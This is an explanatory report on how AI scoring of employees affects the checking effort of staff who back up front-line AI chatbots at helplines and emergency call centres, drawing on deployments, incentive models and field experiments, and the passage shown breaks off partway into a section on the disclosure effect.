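# How AI performance feedback affects the effort of people who back up an AI

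## People who back up an AI, and the AI that scores them

A human backstop is a person whose job includes catching or repairing the failures of an AI system. Organisations that serve the public increasingly need such people, because a chatbot or voice assistant deals with callers first and staff take the cases it cannot finish or gets wrong. Organisations have also begun to use AI to listen to their staff, rate how they handle each contact and pass the ratings to managers. Where an organisation does both, the same employees back up one AI and are rated by another.

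Managers usually defend a front-line AI by pointing to the people who back it up. That defence assumes that those people read the cases, think about them and overrule the AI when it is wrong. If AI ratings of their work make them try harder, the public is safer than it would be with the front-line AI alone. But if the ratings make them try less, or put their effort into the wrong things, they protect the public less, even though the organisation's structure hasn't changed.

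In the United States, 42% of emergency call (911) centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals reported by Carey (2026) in *Survey*. The figure includes centres that are only considering a system.

### How the arrangement works

Suppose a city runs a public helpline that receives 100,000 contacts a year about housing, benefits and repairs. The helpline is invented, but most of its features come from real services.

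The front-line AI is a chatbot that answers everyone first, tries to settle the matter, and closes the case if it classifies it as settled. A 911 director quoted in NTIA's *Improving 911 operations with artificial intelligence*, a page from a US telecommunications agency, said that an AI system took 9,635 calls in April 2024 and that 2,920 of them, about 30%, ended without a call taker. At that rate, the helpline's chatbot would close about 30,000 contacts a year and pass 70,000 to people.

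An escalation is the transfer of a case from the front-line AI to a responder, meaning a person who answers the public, such as an emergency call taker, a crisis counsellor or a customer service worker. Responders usually receive some information about the case from the AI. In Anoka County, Minnesota, an AI assistant for non-emergency calls gives the dispatcher a transcript to read so that they can respond faster, according to Firehouse's *AI Assistants Erica or Eric to Answer Non-emergency Calls in Anoka County* (2026). The helpline's chatbot adds a summary and a label, "routine" or "urgent", to the transcript. Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, describes a familiar sequence in which a customer tries the chatbot, gets no help and is extremely frustrated by the time they reach a human agent.

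The chatbot can pass on a case with the wrong label, which the responder may notice, or wrongly close a case, which nobody will notice unless someone reviews the closed cases. To guard against this, Anoka County has an employee review every call that the assistant handles. Between calls, responders at the helpline review some of the closed contacts. The catch rate is the share of the AI's failures, of both kinds, that people find and repair.

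After each conversation, the AI scorer transcribes it, checks it against a list of criteria and produces a rating. It appeals to managers because it can cover far more conversations than human reviewers can. Scott MacDonald, co-founder of a company that sells such a scorer, told the Detroit television station WXYZ that a person needs about 1 hour 17 minutes to review a seven-minute emergency call. He has a commercial reason to quote a high number, but if reviews took that long at the helpline, one full-time reviewer could get through about 2% of the 70,000 escalated conversations in a year, and reviewing all of them would take a staff of fifty.

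Meanwhile, some members of the public complain. Software sorts the complaints by subject and seriousness, handles the mild ones automatically and sends the rest to a manager, who can compare them with the responder's scores. The responder may then see this information on a dashboard, hear it in a coaching session, or find it reflected in an appraisal or in their pay. All of this is AI-mediated feedback, meaning information about a person's performance that an AI produced, whether it arrives directly or through a manager. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report on research that included a survey of UK call centres. They write that, according to union representatives, scores for "sentiment", an AI's estimate of the emotion in a conversation, can move variable pay by up to 40%.

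### Real deployments

Long Beach, California, has published unusually detailed documents about the AI that scores its 911 calls. The city receives about 600,000 emergency calls a year, and national standards call for reviewing at least 2% of them, or 12,000 (Buono, 2026, *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls*). Short-staffed supervisors had been missing even that target, according to the Long Beach Post's *AI will soon listen to and review 911 calls in Long Beach* (2026). In February 2026 the city was piloting CommsCoach, which scores every call and is made by the Denver company GovWorx.

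The City of Long Beach's *Privacy Evaluation Report Card* describes how the scoring works. OpenAI models answer a series of yes-or-no questions about each call. The city wants to assess tone, professionalism and judgement as well as follow-up questions, so someone has to express even "judgement" as yes-or-no questions. If a caller says "gun", for example, the software checks whether the dispatcher asked the questions that should follow. A poor tone, an argument or a missing question can get a call flagged, and a supervisor then reviews it and coaches the dispatcher. Supervisors can override the software's answers, and the vendor uses their corrections to refine the software.

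Dispatchers, supervisors and trainers can all see the results. Each call counts toward an employee's overall evaluation, Buono reported. The city's policy forbids use for "unsubstantiated disciplinary purposes", which seems to leave room for discipline that a supervisor can substantiate. An AI scores Long Beach's dispatchers, but they don't back up a chatbot. "AI will not take calls," said Reginald Harrison, who directs the department.

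Macomb County, Michigan, bought the same product for $41,000 a year. Its centre takes about 440,000 calls a year, and two supervisors had been reviewing them by hand, according to Government Technology's *AI Will Assist Macomb County, Mich., Dispatch on 911 Calls*. The county planned to launch the product in July 2026. Angela Elsey, the dispatch director, said it would evaluate calls after they ended and that the county would use the results for staff training and feedback. She did not mention pay or discipline. In Government Technology's *Macomb County, Mich., Considers AI-Driven 911 Platform*, she also said the system is not "a bot handling any of our calls".

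Crisis counselling is harder for an AI to rate. Lines for Life, an Oregon organisation that runs crisis lines with staff and about 70 volunteers, trained an AI to evaluate every call on criteria such as "depth of empathy" and the use of open-ended questions. By its estimate, the usual practice is to review about 3% of calls a month. Here too, people take the first contact, and the organisation's clinical chief said that AI "won't be client-facing". Lines for Life says the purpose is training and better quality. It doesn't say who sees an individual counsellor's scores or whether they are used to make decisions about that counsellor.

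Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates, is the most contested case. The Guardian reported in October 2026 that the firm's system, built on an OpenAI model, assesses more than 50 aspects of each call. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) adds that the system awards a percentage score and gives managers pass and fail results, which they use to analyse employees' performance. A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". The firm replied that nobody had made a formal complaint or grievance and that nobody had referred to the system negatively in a recent staff survey.

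*Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the firm also said the tool is not a decision-maker. That may well be true, but the score can still be most of what a manager knows about someone's work. The same article mentions that the firm uses the system partly to raise sales, so a good score may not mean that a bereaved client got good help. Neither Rose nor bdnews24.com reports that an AI answers clients first.

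San Diego comes closest to having both an AI that people back up and an AI that scores those people. Callers to the police non-emergency line there speak first to an AI agent, which helps sort the calls, according to a contract Axios obtained through a records request (*Scoop*, 2026). The same product can track whether dispatchers follow protocol and flag their mistakes. In May 2026 the police were not using that feature, and a spokesperson said they would have to consult the dispatchers' union before they did. Turning it on would then require a change of settings but no new software.

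Elsewhere, the two parts are found in separate organisations. An overview of AI in emergency centres by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), describes Jefferson County, Colorado, where an AI assistant processes up to 40% of calls on administrative lines, and Hamilton County, Tennessee, where software alerts supervisors to critical calls as they happen. None of these organisations is known to combine every step.

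### Software that sorts complaints

The complaint step has its own examples, though they concern police officers, health practitioners and drivers, not people behind a chatbot.

The Metropolitan Police in London confirmed in February 2026 that it was piloting software from the US data company Palantir that gives each officer a risk score. The inputs include sickness, absence, overtime and large numbers of public complaints, whether or not the force upheld them, according to Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* (2026). Scores above a threshold go to the professional standards department. The Police Federation, which represents officers, called this "automated suspicion". *Met Palantir pilot* (Adshead, 2026) examined the force's data protection assessment and found gaps in transparency and staff consultation. By December 2026, Palantir was back at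 the force for a pilot after the mayor had blocked an earlier deal, according to *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026).

Researchers who built a comparable score for Australian health practitioners acknowledged the weakness of counting complaints that nobody upheld. They suggested recalculating the score at each new complaint to show a regulator which cases deserve a closer look. But one of the researchers, Spittal, told Aged Care Insite that a practitioner may score high because of their field and pose no danger to patients. A responder who takes the angriest escalated callers would be in much the same position.

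Uber, the ride-hailing company, does this sorting on a larger scale. Its automated systems largely handle reports of staring, leering or flirting by logging the complaint and sending the driver a link to optional training, according to Newser's *Sexual misconduct report often doesn't sideline an Uber driver*. After three such notations, a driver can lose their account. People get involved near the end of the process. Uber said in *Driver access to the platform* (2023) that it bans nobody over a safety report without human review, and in *Fairness in the driver seat* that a person evaluates every appeal.

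These assurances cover the final decision, but much of the protection depends on how reports are first sorted. The Star's *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* (2025) describes a Texas driver whom a jury convicted of sexually assaulting a child. Passengers had complained several times about an extra person in the car. Uber said it gave drivers leeway on such reports because passengers sometimes booked a shared ride by mistake.

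### Four ways to miss the same danger

Suppose a tenant writes to the helpline to chase a boiler repair and mentions that the whole family has headaches that clear up when they go out. This pattern is a warning sign of carbon monoxide, which faulty boilers can give off. The chatbot misses the danger, labels the case "repair, routine", and escalates it only because it cannot find the appointment. The responder misses the danger too and books an engineer for the following week.

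One explanation is disengagement, a fall in effort (the attention, time and initiative a person puts into a case). On this explanation, the responder stopped reading transcripts some months ago and now works from the summary line. Disengagement can affect the whole job or only one kind of case, such as those marked routine.

The responder may instead have read every word and wondered about the headaches, but then gone along with the AI's label. Accepting an AI's judgement in place of one's own is called deference.

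Deskilling is a decline in what someone can do unaided, as distinct from what they choose to do. Perhaps the responder read carefully and was willing to overrule the chatbot, but no longer recognised the pattern. Five years ago, when boiler calls were common, the same person would have caught it. A new recruit who never learned the signs has a training gap rather than deskilling.

It is also possible that effort shifted toward what the AI scores rather than falling. The AI checks for a greeting, an apology, a confirmed address and an offered time, but for nothing about symptoms. The responder attends closely to all four items and scores 96%.

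In each version, the helpline's records look nearly the same, showing a wrong label accepted and a case closed. This makes deference hard to measure. Researchers usually count how often people accept an AI's wrong answers, but that count includes responders who never read the transcript. A better test gives comparable responders the same case with and without the label. If the label causes the miss, those who never saw it should do better. An unhurried exercise with no AI present can test for deskilling when the results are compared with the person's own earlier ones. A log of who opened the transcript helps detect disengagement, and adding a question about symptoms to the scorer's list would show whether responders attend to whatever is scored. Managers can also place cases with known errors, called seeded test cases, in the normal workload, but these measure how often responders catch errors,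 not why they miss them. In practice the reasons mix, and a tired responder may well defer more.

### Three grades of evidence

Few studies cover people who back up an AI and are also scored by one, so most conclusions about this arrangement have to come from research on similar situations. How well those conclusions apply depends on how similar the situations are.

Full-arrangement studies examine people who take over from a front-line AI while an AI scorer rates them, so they can answer the question directly. Single-part studies examine one part of this arrangement in a setting otherwise like the real one. For example, an experiment might give AI feedback to customer service workers who don't back up a chatbot, or a trial might have human reviewers check an AI's answers without receiving a score. Analogies come from other kinds of work that share a feature with this arrangement. Airline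 pilots who supervise an autopilot also watch a machine that is nearly always right, but they differ from helpline staff in training, status and the personal consequences of missing something.

The grades measure how closely a study matches the whole arrangement, which is separate from the study's quality. A large randomised experiment on one part can deserve more trust than a handful of interviews at an organisation that runs the whole thing. Combining findings about separate parts is difficult because it assumes that each part works the same way when the others are present. Feedback that improves how people handle an ordinary mix of calls may have a different effect once a chatbot has taken the easy ones and left them with calls like the tenant's boiler problem, labelled "routine".

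## What makes checking worth a responder's effort

When the tenant's boiler case arrives marked "routine", the responder can act on the chatbot's summary or read the whole transcript first. Reading takes about two minutes and usually turns up nothing. A simple model shows when those two minutes are worth it to the responder. It assumes the responder weighs only gains and losses, which is too narrow, but it makes the effect of duty and fear easier to see later.

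Let c be what it costs the responder to check one case, q the chance that the AI got the case wrong, and B what the responder gains from catching a failure. B could be a bonus, or praise that the responder values as much as a bonus. If a check always finds the failure when there is one, the average check brings in q times B, so checking pays only if

qB ≥ c.

Suppose c is $0.50, the value of two minutes to someone who earns $15 an hour. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a responder has to check 20 cases on average to catch one error. That is $10 of effort, so B must be at least $10 for checking to be worthwhile. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, each catch takes 200 checks and B must be at least $100, even though each check is no harder and a gas leak is just as dangerous. If checks catch only half of the errors, both minimums double.

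A responder's effort depends on what they believe q to be. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled workers who divide limited effort among many tasks that they share with an AI. When the workers judged the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raised total output, because they moved effort to where it did more good. When they overrated the AI, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI lowered total output. So a responder who checks less as the chatbot improves may be using their time well. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and a missed failure would cost the public $50, a $0.50 check prevents $0.25 of harm on average and isn't worth doing. If a missed failure would cost $10,000, the same check prevents $50 of harm on average, and the organisation needs a way to make checking worth the responder's effort.

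### What the AI scorer adds

An AI scorer can make checking more expensive. Suppose it rates responders partly on how quickly they finish, and part of their pay depends on the rating. Each transcript they read then costs them some pay, which we can call s, and the condition becomes

qB ≥ c + s.

If s is also $0.50, a check costs $1.00 in all and the required reward doubles, to $20 at an error rate of 5% and $200 at 0.5%. For a responder who handles 30 cases a day, the lost pay would be $15 a day, or an hour's wages.

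A scorer can also encourage checking by giving credit for asking about symptoms, in which case s may be negative and the required reward falls. The model therefore predicts that AI scoring reduces checking when the criteria penalise the time it takes, not in general.

The change could be abrupt. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the model, a very small difference in how well two workers spot errors could lead one to check and the other not to check at all. At the helpline, a scorer that adds a few cents to the cost of each check might have no effect on most responders but stop a few from checking altogether.

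### Giving people something to find

Managers can make checking turn up errors more often by adding test cases seeded with errors. If these make up 5% of the workload and the AI is wrong in 0.5% of the rest, the chance of finding an error rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%. The smallest reward per catch that makes checking worthwhile then changes as follows.

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Effort only | Effort plus $0.50 in lost pay | Effort plus lost pay, with 5% seeded cases |
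|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $20 | $10.26 |
| 0.5% | $100 | $200 | $18.26 |

Seeding cases with deliberate failures increases the incentive to check most where real failures are rarest. It works only if responders cannot tell seeded failures from real ones and they earn the same reward for catching either.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) propose a related scheme in which workers earn a bonus only for correcting the seeded errors. They show mathematically that workers' effort then depends on how common the seeded errors are and how large the bonus is, not on the AI's own error rate. Their experiments simulated workers who respond to pay as the theory assumes, so they cannot show whether real people would respond that way.

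Yin and colleagues suggest making such cases either by altering a correct AI output or by reusing an old one that was wrong and has since been corrected. Old mistakes are harder to recognise as tests because the AI really made them. They would suit the helpline's review of closed contacts, where nobody is waiting for a reply. If test cases made up 5% of the escalated stream, responders would have to answer about 3,700 invented contacts a year alongside the 70,000 real ones, while real callers queued.

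### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied the same problem from the employer's side. In their model, the employer can't see how much effort workers put into checking, so it pays them for accurate results, and they check only as much as the pay makes worthwhile. The pay needed to keep them checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so it rises as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

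A more accurate AI can raise the employer's costs if the employer pays for every accurate result, including those the AI got right by itself. Suppose a bonus of $10 per correct result makes checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. If the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the bonus has to be $100. Nearly every result is correct, so the employer's cost rises from about $10 per case to about $100. If the employer could identify the errors that responders caught and pay only for those, the bonuses would average $0.50 per case with either AI.

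Yin and colleagues showed that under any payment scheme that depends only on whether the final results are correct, the required pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. For simple payments per result, the minimum pay rises at least tenfold when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. For more elaborate schemes, the minimum they could prove rises only logarithmically, by about 80% over the same range for a worker who doesn't mind risk, so cheaper contracts may be possible.

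The theorem also doesn't apply to a bonus paid only for catches, because that bonus depends on the AI's first answer as well as the final result. The helpline could offer one, since it has the chatbot's original labels on file. But someone would have to confirm that each correction was right, and a responder who dislikes risk would want more than $0.50 per case on average if the pay came as a rare $100 bonus.

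The paradox can make a less reliable AI the rational choice. Suppose that each failure that reaches the public costs an organisation $10,000 and that the organisation pays for accurate results. With an AI that fails 5% of the time, it can have every case checked for about $10 each. With one that fails 0.5% of the time, full checking costs about $100 per case, and skipping checks costs $50 per case in failures. The less reliable AI with full checking is therefore the cheapest option. If a failure costs only $1,000, the cheapest option is the more reliable AI with no checking, at $5 per case. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, lists choosing a less reliable AI and forgoing checks among the rational responses to the paradox, along with delaying the adoption of advanced AI.

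The calculation leaves out one reason for a public helpline to reject the less reliable AI. If the chatbot is wrong about 0.5% of the 30,000 contacts it closes each year, 150 people go without help, and at 5% the number is 1,500. Checking escalated cases more closely doesn't help these people, because the chatbot never escalated their contacts. The argument for a less reliable AI therefore holds only where a person looks at everything it does.

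A better solution is for the AI's failures to be predictable. Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.5% of all cases, but 90% of its failures fall in a recognisable 5% of cases, such as repairs where someone mentions feeling ill. The AI is wrong 9% of the time in that group, so a reward of about $5.60 per catch is enough to make checking worthwhile. In all other cases, the reward would have to be about $950. Responders who check only the first group find 90% of the failures with a twentieth of the effort of checking everything. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls judging when to let the AI handle a task and when to step in "an incredibly powerful skill".

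Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion from data on how people use AI predictions. People tried less hard when the AI was confident, and the best policy automated the confident cases and gave the uncertain ones to people. This policy works only as well as the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes. A chatbot that misclassifies the tenant's message as an ordinary boiler repair may well do so with high confidence. The responder also needs a quick way to identify risky cases, such as a flag on the word "headaches", because otherwise sorting the cases takes as long as checking them.

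### Who has the final say

Pay is only one way to get people to try. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines who should make the final decision when there are no bonuses. In the model, an employee and an AI each try to find out which of several options is best. The AI succeeds with a fixed probability and at no extra cost, while the employee's probability of success depends on effort. The employee cares which option the organisation picks, but has a slightly different favourite from the organisation's. Whoever has authority acts on their own finding if they have one and otherwise accepts the other's.

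If the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing. If the employee has authority, their work also lets them choose the option they prefer over the AI's, so they have more reason to do it. In both cases, they put in less effort as the AI improves.

An AI that usually succeeds can still leave an organisation worse off, because the employee backing it up makes less effort. Suppose the AI finds the organisation's best option 80% of the time. That option is worth 1 to the organisation and the employee's favourite is worth 0.9, while the employee gets half as much from the organisation's best option as from their own favourite. With one of the cost functions that Athey and colleagues use, the employee has a 20% chance of working out the options if the AI decides and a 60% chance if the employee decides. The organisation gets about 0.84 on average in the first case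 and 0.86 in the second. Without the AI, the employee would always do the work and the organisation would get 0.90. In this example, the AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before the organisation is better off having it.

In this example, effort falls sharply as the AI improves. If it fell only slightly, a better AI would help. Athey and colleagues find that when effort falls sharply, an organisation may gain from an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even from an "antagonistic" one, whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work to avoid them. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters put in less effort with a better AI.

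Responders at the helpline have formal authority over the cases that reach them, but they may have less authority in practice. If the scorer marks down anyone who changes a label, or if a change needs a supervisor's approval, responders gain less from finding out that the label is wrong. On this model, they would read less even though no rule about reading has changed.

### What happens to work that nobody measures

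A responder has several things to do in one conversation, and an AI scorer can measure some of them much better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines this kind of problem, starting with teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Such teachers may work harder, but critics feared that they would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills on the test.

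The clearest result concerns a building contractor whose customer can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor doesn't mind a certain amount of work and will divide it as the customer asks. They also assume that attention to one task can replace attention to another minute for minute. With a fixed fee, the contractor attends to both punctuality and detail. If the customer adds even a small bonus for punctuality, only time spent on punctuality earns extra money, so the contractor gives it all their attention. The customer therefore does best to offer no bonus.

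In practice, attention is rarely so easy to move. For the general case, if we leave out risk, their result comes down to a subtraction:

best bonus = value of the measured work − (value of the unmeasured work × how much of it the measured work displaces).

Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth $1 to the helpline and an extra unit of attention to danger is worth $5. If each unit of measured work displaces a tenth of a unit of attention, the best bonus is $0.50 per unit. If it displaces a fifth, the best bonus is zero, and if it displaces more, the helpline should discourage the measured work. The two kinds of work can also support each other, in which case the best bonus is more than $1.

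Rewarding politeness may do little harm, and could even help, unless politeness turns into a script that takes up the conversation. A polite responder can still read the transcript, and a caller who feels at ease may mention the headaches. Rewarding short calls, however, takes attention directly from detecting danger, because every minute spent asking about symptoms makes the call longer. The scorer can hardly measure how well responders detect danger, because nobody has a list of the dangers they missed.

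In 1991, Holmstrom and Milgrom used courtesy as an example of something that nobody could measure. AI scorers now rate it on every call, along with empathy and tone. Under their theory, better measurement helps with the work a scorer can measure, but the remaining work may suffer because it has to compete with more measured work for effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The helpline could have separate staff on fixed pay review closed contacts. It couldn't split the boiler call this way, because the danger came up during a routine repair.

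### Duty, pride and fear

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without suitable incentives to verify an AI's recommendations accepted them by default, even when their own judgement would have been better. Targeted bonuses improved the joint results, but people then completed fewer tasks and sometimes relied too little on an AI that was better than they were. Rewards can therefore change behaviour, but crisis counsellors and 911 dispatchers don't do their jobs for a bonus on each error they catch, and the study doesn't show that people with a strong sense of duty need one.

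To add duty to the model, we need to distinguish two kinds. Some people care about outcomes, so they are proud of a catch and would feel terrible about a miss. This has the same effect as a larger B. Suppose a responder values a catch at $80 without any bonus, and a check costs $0.50. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a check is worth $4.00 to them, so they check. At 0.5% it is worth only $0.40, so they don't. The main conclusion therefore still holds for these people, though their effort falls later as the AI improves. The employee in Athey and colleagues' model also gets no bonus and still puts in less effort as the AI improves.

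Other people care about doing the check properly, whether or not it finds anything. A nurse, for example, counts the instruments after every operation without working out the odds each time. If a responder values a proper check at $0.60 for its own sake, they will check however rare failures become, so the paradox doesn't apply to them. Knowledge at Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. The incentive argument doesn't support that claim for norms of this second kind, although people may find it hard to stay alert even when they want to.

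Fear of a public mistake resembles the first kind of duty. Huang and colleagues' model adds the reward for success to the loss from failure and multiplies the sum by the AI's error rate, so fear also weakens as failures become rare. It can still be powerful. Suppose losing the job would cost a responder $20,000 and one miss in a hundred leads to dismissal. Each miss then costs $200 on average. A check is therefore worth $1.00 at an error rate of 0.5%, just enough to cover the effort and the lost pay, but only $0.10 at an error rate of 0.05%.

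Fear of punishment weakens the claim that getting responders to check must become ruinously expensive. Yin and colleagues assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which rules out fines and leaves out the threat of dismissal. A threat costs the employer little as long as people respond to it by checking. But it works only if someone can trace a miss to the responder, and a mislabelled repair may never be discovered.

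The multitask result holds even if workers aren't selfish. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a fair amount of good work on a fixed wage, and that a bonus does harm by redirecting that work. A responder who cares about danger for its own sake won't stop attending to it for a small bonus, so the bonus shifts less effort than in the contractor's case. Where the tasks compete for time, it still shifts effort in the same direction.

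The cost that a scorer adds matters even to the most conscientious responders. The responder who values a proper check at $0.60 would make it at a cost of $0.50, whatever the chatbot's error rate. If the scorer deducts another $0.50 for the time the check takes, the total cost is $1.00, and a sense of duty alone is no longer enough to justify the check.

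## Does being scored by AI raise or lower effort?

An AI score can give responders information about how they handle cases and where they could improve. It can also serve as a judgement that affects their standing with managers and colleagues, and sometimes their pay.

Suppose the helpline's scorer gives a responder 62% for follow-up questions. A coach plays back one of the calls and points out the missing question. Next time, the responder knows what to look for in a transcript and can check it in one minute instead of two. The cost of a check falls from $0.50 to $0.25, so half the reward is enough to make checking worthwhile. But if the score also goes into an appraisal, the responder has a reason to raise it in whatever way the scorer rewards, and less reason to make any check that lowers it.

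Field studies provide fairly good evidence that AI feedback can improve people's results when managers use it for coaching. They show much less about effort, because nearly all of them measured what people produced or how they felt about the feedback. None of the studies in this section reports that its participants backed up an AI, so they are evidence only about the effects of being scored by one.

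Feedback had mixed effects long before AI. Bernstein and Li (2026), in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, summarise a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi, who pooled 607 measured effects of feedback on performance. On average people improved, but in 38% of cases they got worse. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works best when it directs attention to the task, and less well when it makes people think about what it implies about them. A percentage next to a responder's name seems more likely to make them think about themselves than a recording marked to show the question they failed to ask.

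### Coaching with data on every call

The most detailed evidence of gains comes from the call centre of a large financial company in western Europe, whose customers phone about matters such as pensions. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, analysed 187,839 calls that 147 agents handled in 2023. Each agent met a trainer about every two weeks. At first, the trainer picked three calls to discuss. Then, in May and July, the trainers of four teams began to receive AI-generated data on every call, including its topic, the caller's time on hold and the agent's choice of words. A fifth team carried on as before, for comparison. Agents saw only the data that their trainers chose to show them.

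Agents with the new training finished calls about 60 seconds faster, a 9% drop by the researchers' preferred estimate and 11% or 14% by others. Agents with less than four months in the job improved by 17% and longer-serving agents by 7%. The company had only five teams, so some other change in one of them could explain part of the difference. But the teams that started in May had similar drops to those that started in July, which makes a coincidence less likely.

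Handling time measures output, so a shorter call could reflect either more skill or less effort. About 32 of the 60 seconds saved came from less talking and 23 from less time on hold. Agents put callers on hold to look something up or ask a colleague. Fouarge and colleagues interpret the shorter holds as a sign that agents knew more, and new agents did improve most on the topics they had found hard. But agents who stopped looking things up would also have shorter holds.

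The company had no separate measure of whether the answers were right. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, but the increase was only marginally significant and customers rated just 7% of calls. Satisfaction didn't fall, which is reassuring, but customers may be satisfied with a wrong answer. The tenant with the faulty boiler, for example, might give top marks to a responder who quickly booked an engineer for next week.

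The tool also labelled "hedge words", such as "maybe" and "I think", as poor style, and longer-serving agents used them about 10% less after the training. Using fewer hedge words may well make a pension company sound more competent. But a helpline responder who suspects that the chatbot's label is wrong has good reason to say "maybe", and a scorer that penalises the word could discourage people from voicing doubts.

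Experienced people don't always gain from AI feedback. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity*, a conference paper on a large randomised experiment with sales workers, reports that an "AI supervisor" raised the productivity of the lowest-ranked workers and lowered that of the highest-ranked, largely because the top workers became less efficient at engaging customers. This too is a measure of output, so it doesn't show whether they tried less or followed advice that suited them badly. If a helpline sends its hardest escalated cases to its best people, a gain in average productivity could hide a loss on those cases.

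### When staff see their own numbers

Organisations can also show people their scores directly. In an experiment published in 2026 in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*, Hisham Abdulhalim and colleagues tested this with customer service agents at a US software company. Their AI used the transcript and features of the call, such as interruptions and length, to predict how satisfied each customer would be. One group of agents received the usual coaching. Others could also open a dashboard with daily feedback, which for some included a comparison with their team's average.

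Nordqvist (2026) found in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* that offering agents an AI feedback dashboard had little overall effect. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but less when they also saw how they compared with colleagues. This fits the idea that people benefit less from information when they feel judged. However, agents who choose to look at feedback may already be keener to improve than those who don't, so requiring everyone to look might not have the same effect.

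The improvement was also in the AI's predicted rating, not in ratings from customers, and the same model produced both the feedback and this measure of success. If the AI has learned that satisfied customers usually have calls with few interruptions, an agent can score better by interrupting less, whether or not the customer gets more help. Nordqvist notes that three of the authors were current or former employees of the company, but using one model for both feedback and measurement is a more serious problem for judging effort.

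Bernstein and Li came closer to measuring effort in an experiment at a gas company in the southeastern United States. Sensors in mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices already recorded how they spent their days, and supervisors discussed the figures with them. In the experiment, 31 mechanics at four randomly selected work centres got direct access to the figures for everyone at their centre, while another 92 at seven other centres still relied on their supervisors for them.

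The mechanics with access cut their nonproductive time by 3.4 percentage points, from about 31% of the working day. That is a fall of 11%, or about 16 minutes in an eight-hour day. By the central estimates, about 13 of those minutes went to productive work (driving to customers and doing jobs) and 3 to support work such as training and vehicle upkeep, but neither increase was statistically significant.

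Bernstein and Li conclude that the mechanics mainly wanted to avoid a bad number, and that they moved time to whatever was most convenient. The mechanics' comments support this. One said the aim was to "conform, not excel". Still, the study was small and may have missed a real increase in productive work.

Money can't explain much of the change, because a mechanic's bonus was at most 2.5% of pay and depended on the whole company's results, while promotion depended mainly on length of service. Seeing the numbers, and knowing that colleagues could see them too, was apparently enough. But the sensors recorded how people used their time, not how closely they paid attention, and unlike an AI scorer, they didn't rate the quality of the work.

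The gas company had agreed on its categories with the mechanics. At a helpline, a responder who wanted to avoid standing out would spend more time reading transcripts if the dashboard counted that time as work, and less if it counted it as idle.

### Who responds to being watched

Access to the data had the largest effect on mechanics who felt their supervisors gave them little support. Their productive time rose by 9.4 percentage points, while their nonproductive time fell by 5.3 points and their time on support work (training, maintenance and helping colleagues) fell by 4.1. The fall in support work narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If that fall was real, these mechanics gained some of their extra productive time by doing less support work.

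Mechanics with little intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) also cut their nonproductive time substantially, by 6.7 points. Those with more intrinsic motivation showed no clear change. These comparisons are somewhat uncertain because only 51% of mechanics answered the survey that measured motivation and support, and few of those can have been among the 31 with access.

An older experiment found a similar split in a call centre. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how often a US telemarketing company monitored its employees during their normal work. The experiment involved 768 employees who phoned potential donors to a nonprofit organisation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. When monitoring fell, a significant fraction cheated or shirked more, as people would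 if they weighed only the gains and the chance of getting caught. But a substantial proportion didn't change their behaviour.

Employees who took advantage of weaker monitoring tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. The researchers compared bad calls with good ones, so they measured misconduct in employees' output more than the attention employees gave each call. The monitoring didn't involve an AI.

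The two experiments suggest that monitoring changes behaviour most among people who have little goodwill or interest in the work. An AI scorer can monitor every call, so it should leave these people less room to neglect whatever it scores. A resentful responder could still put less effort into unscored work, such as reading transcripts before a call. If scoring makes more people feel unfairly treated, it could also increase the number who want to do this. Neither experiment tested this possibility, but it is a reason to study what people think of AI scores as well as what they produce under them.

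### The disclosure effect

People may respond worse to feedback simply because they know it comes from an AI. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this the disclosure effect in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, and they measured it separately from the quality of the feedback. Their experiment involved 265 recently hired employees at a large financial services company in Asia, who phoned people with overdue loans.

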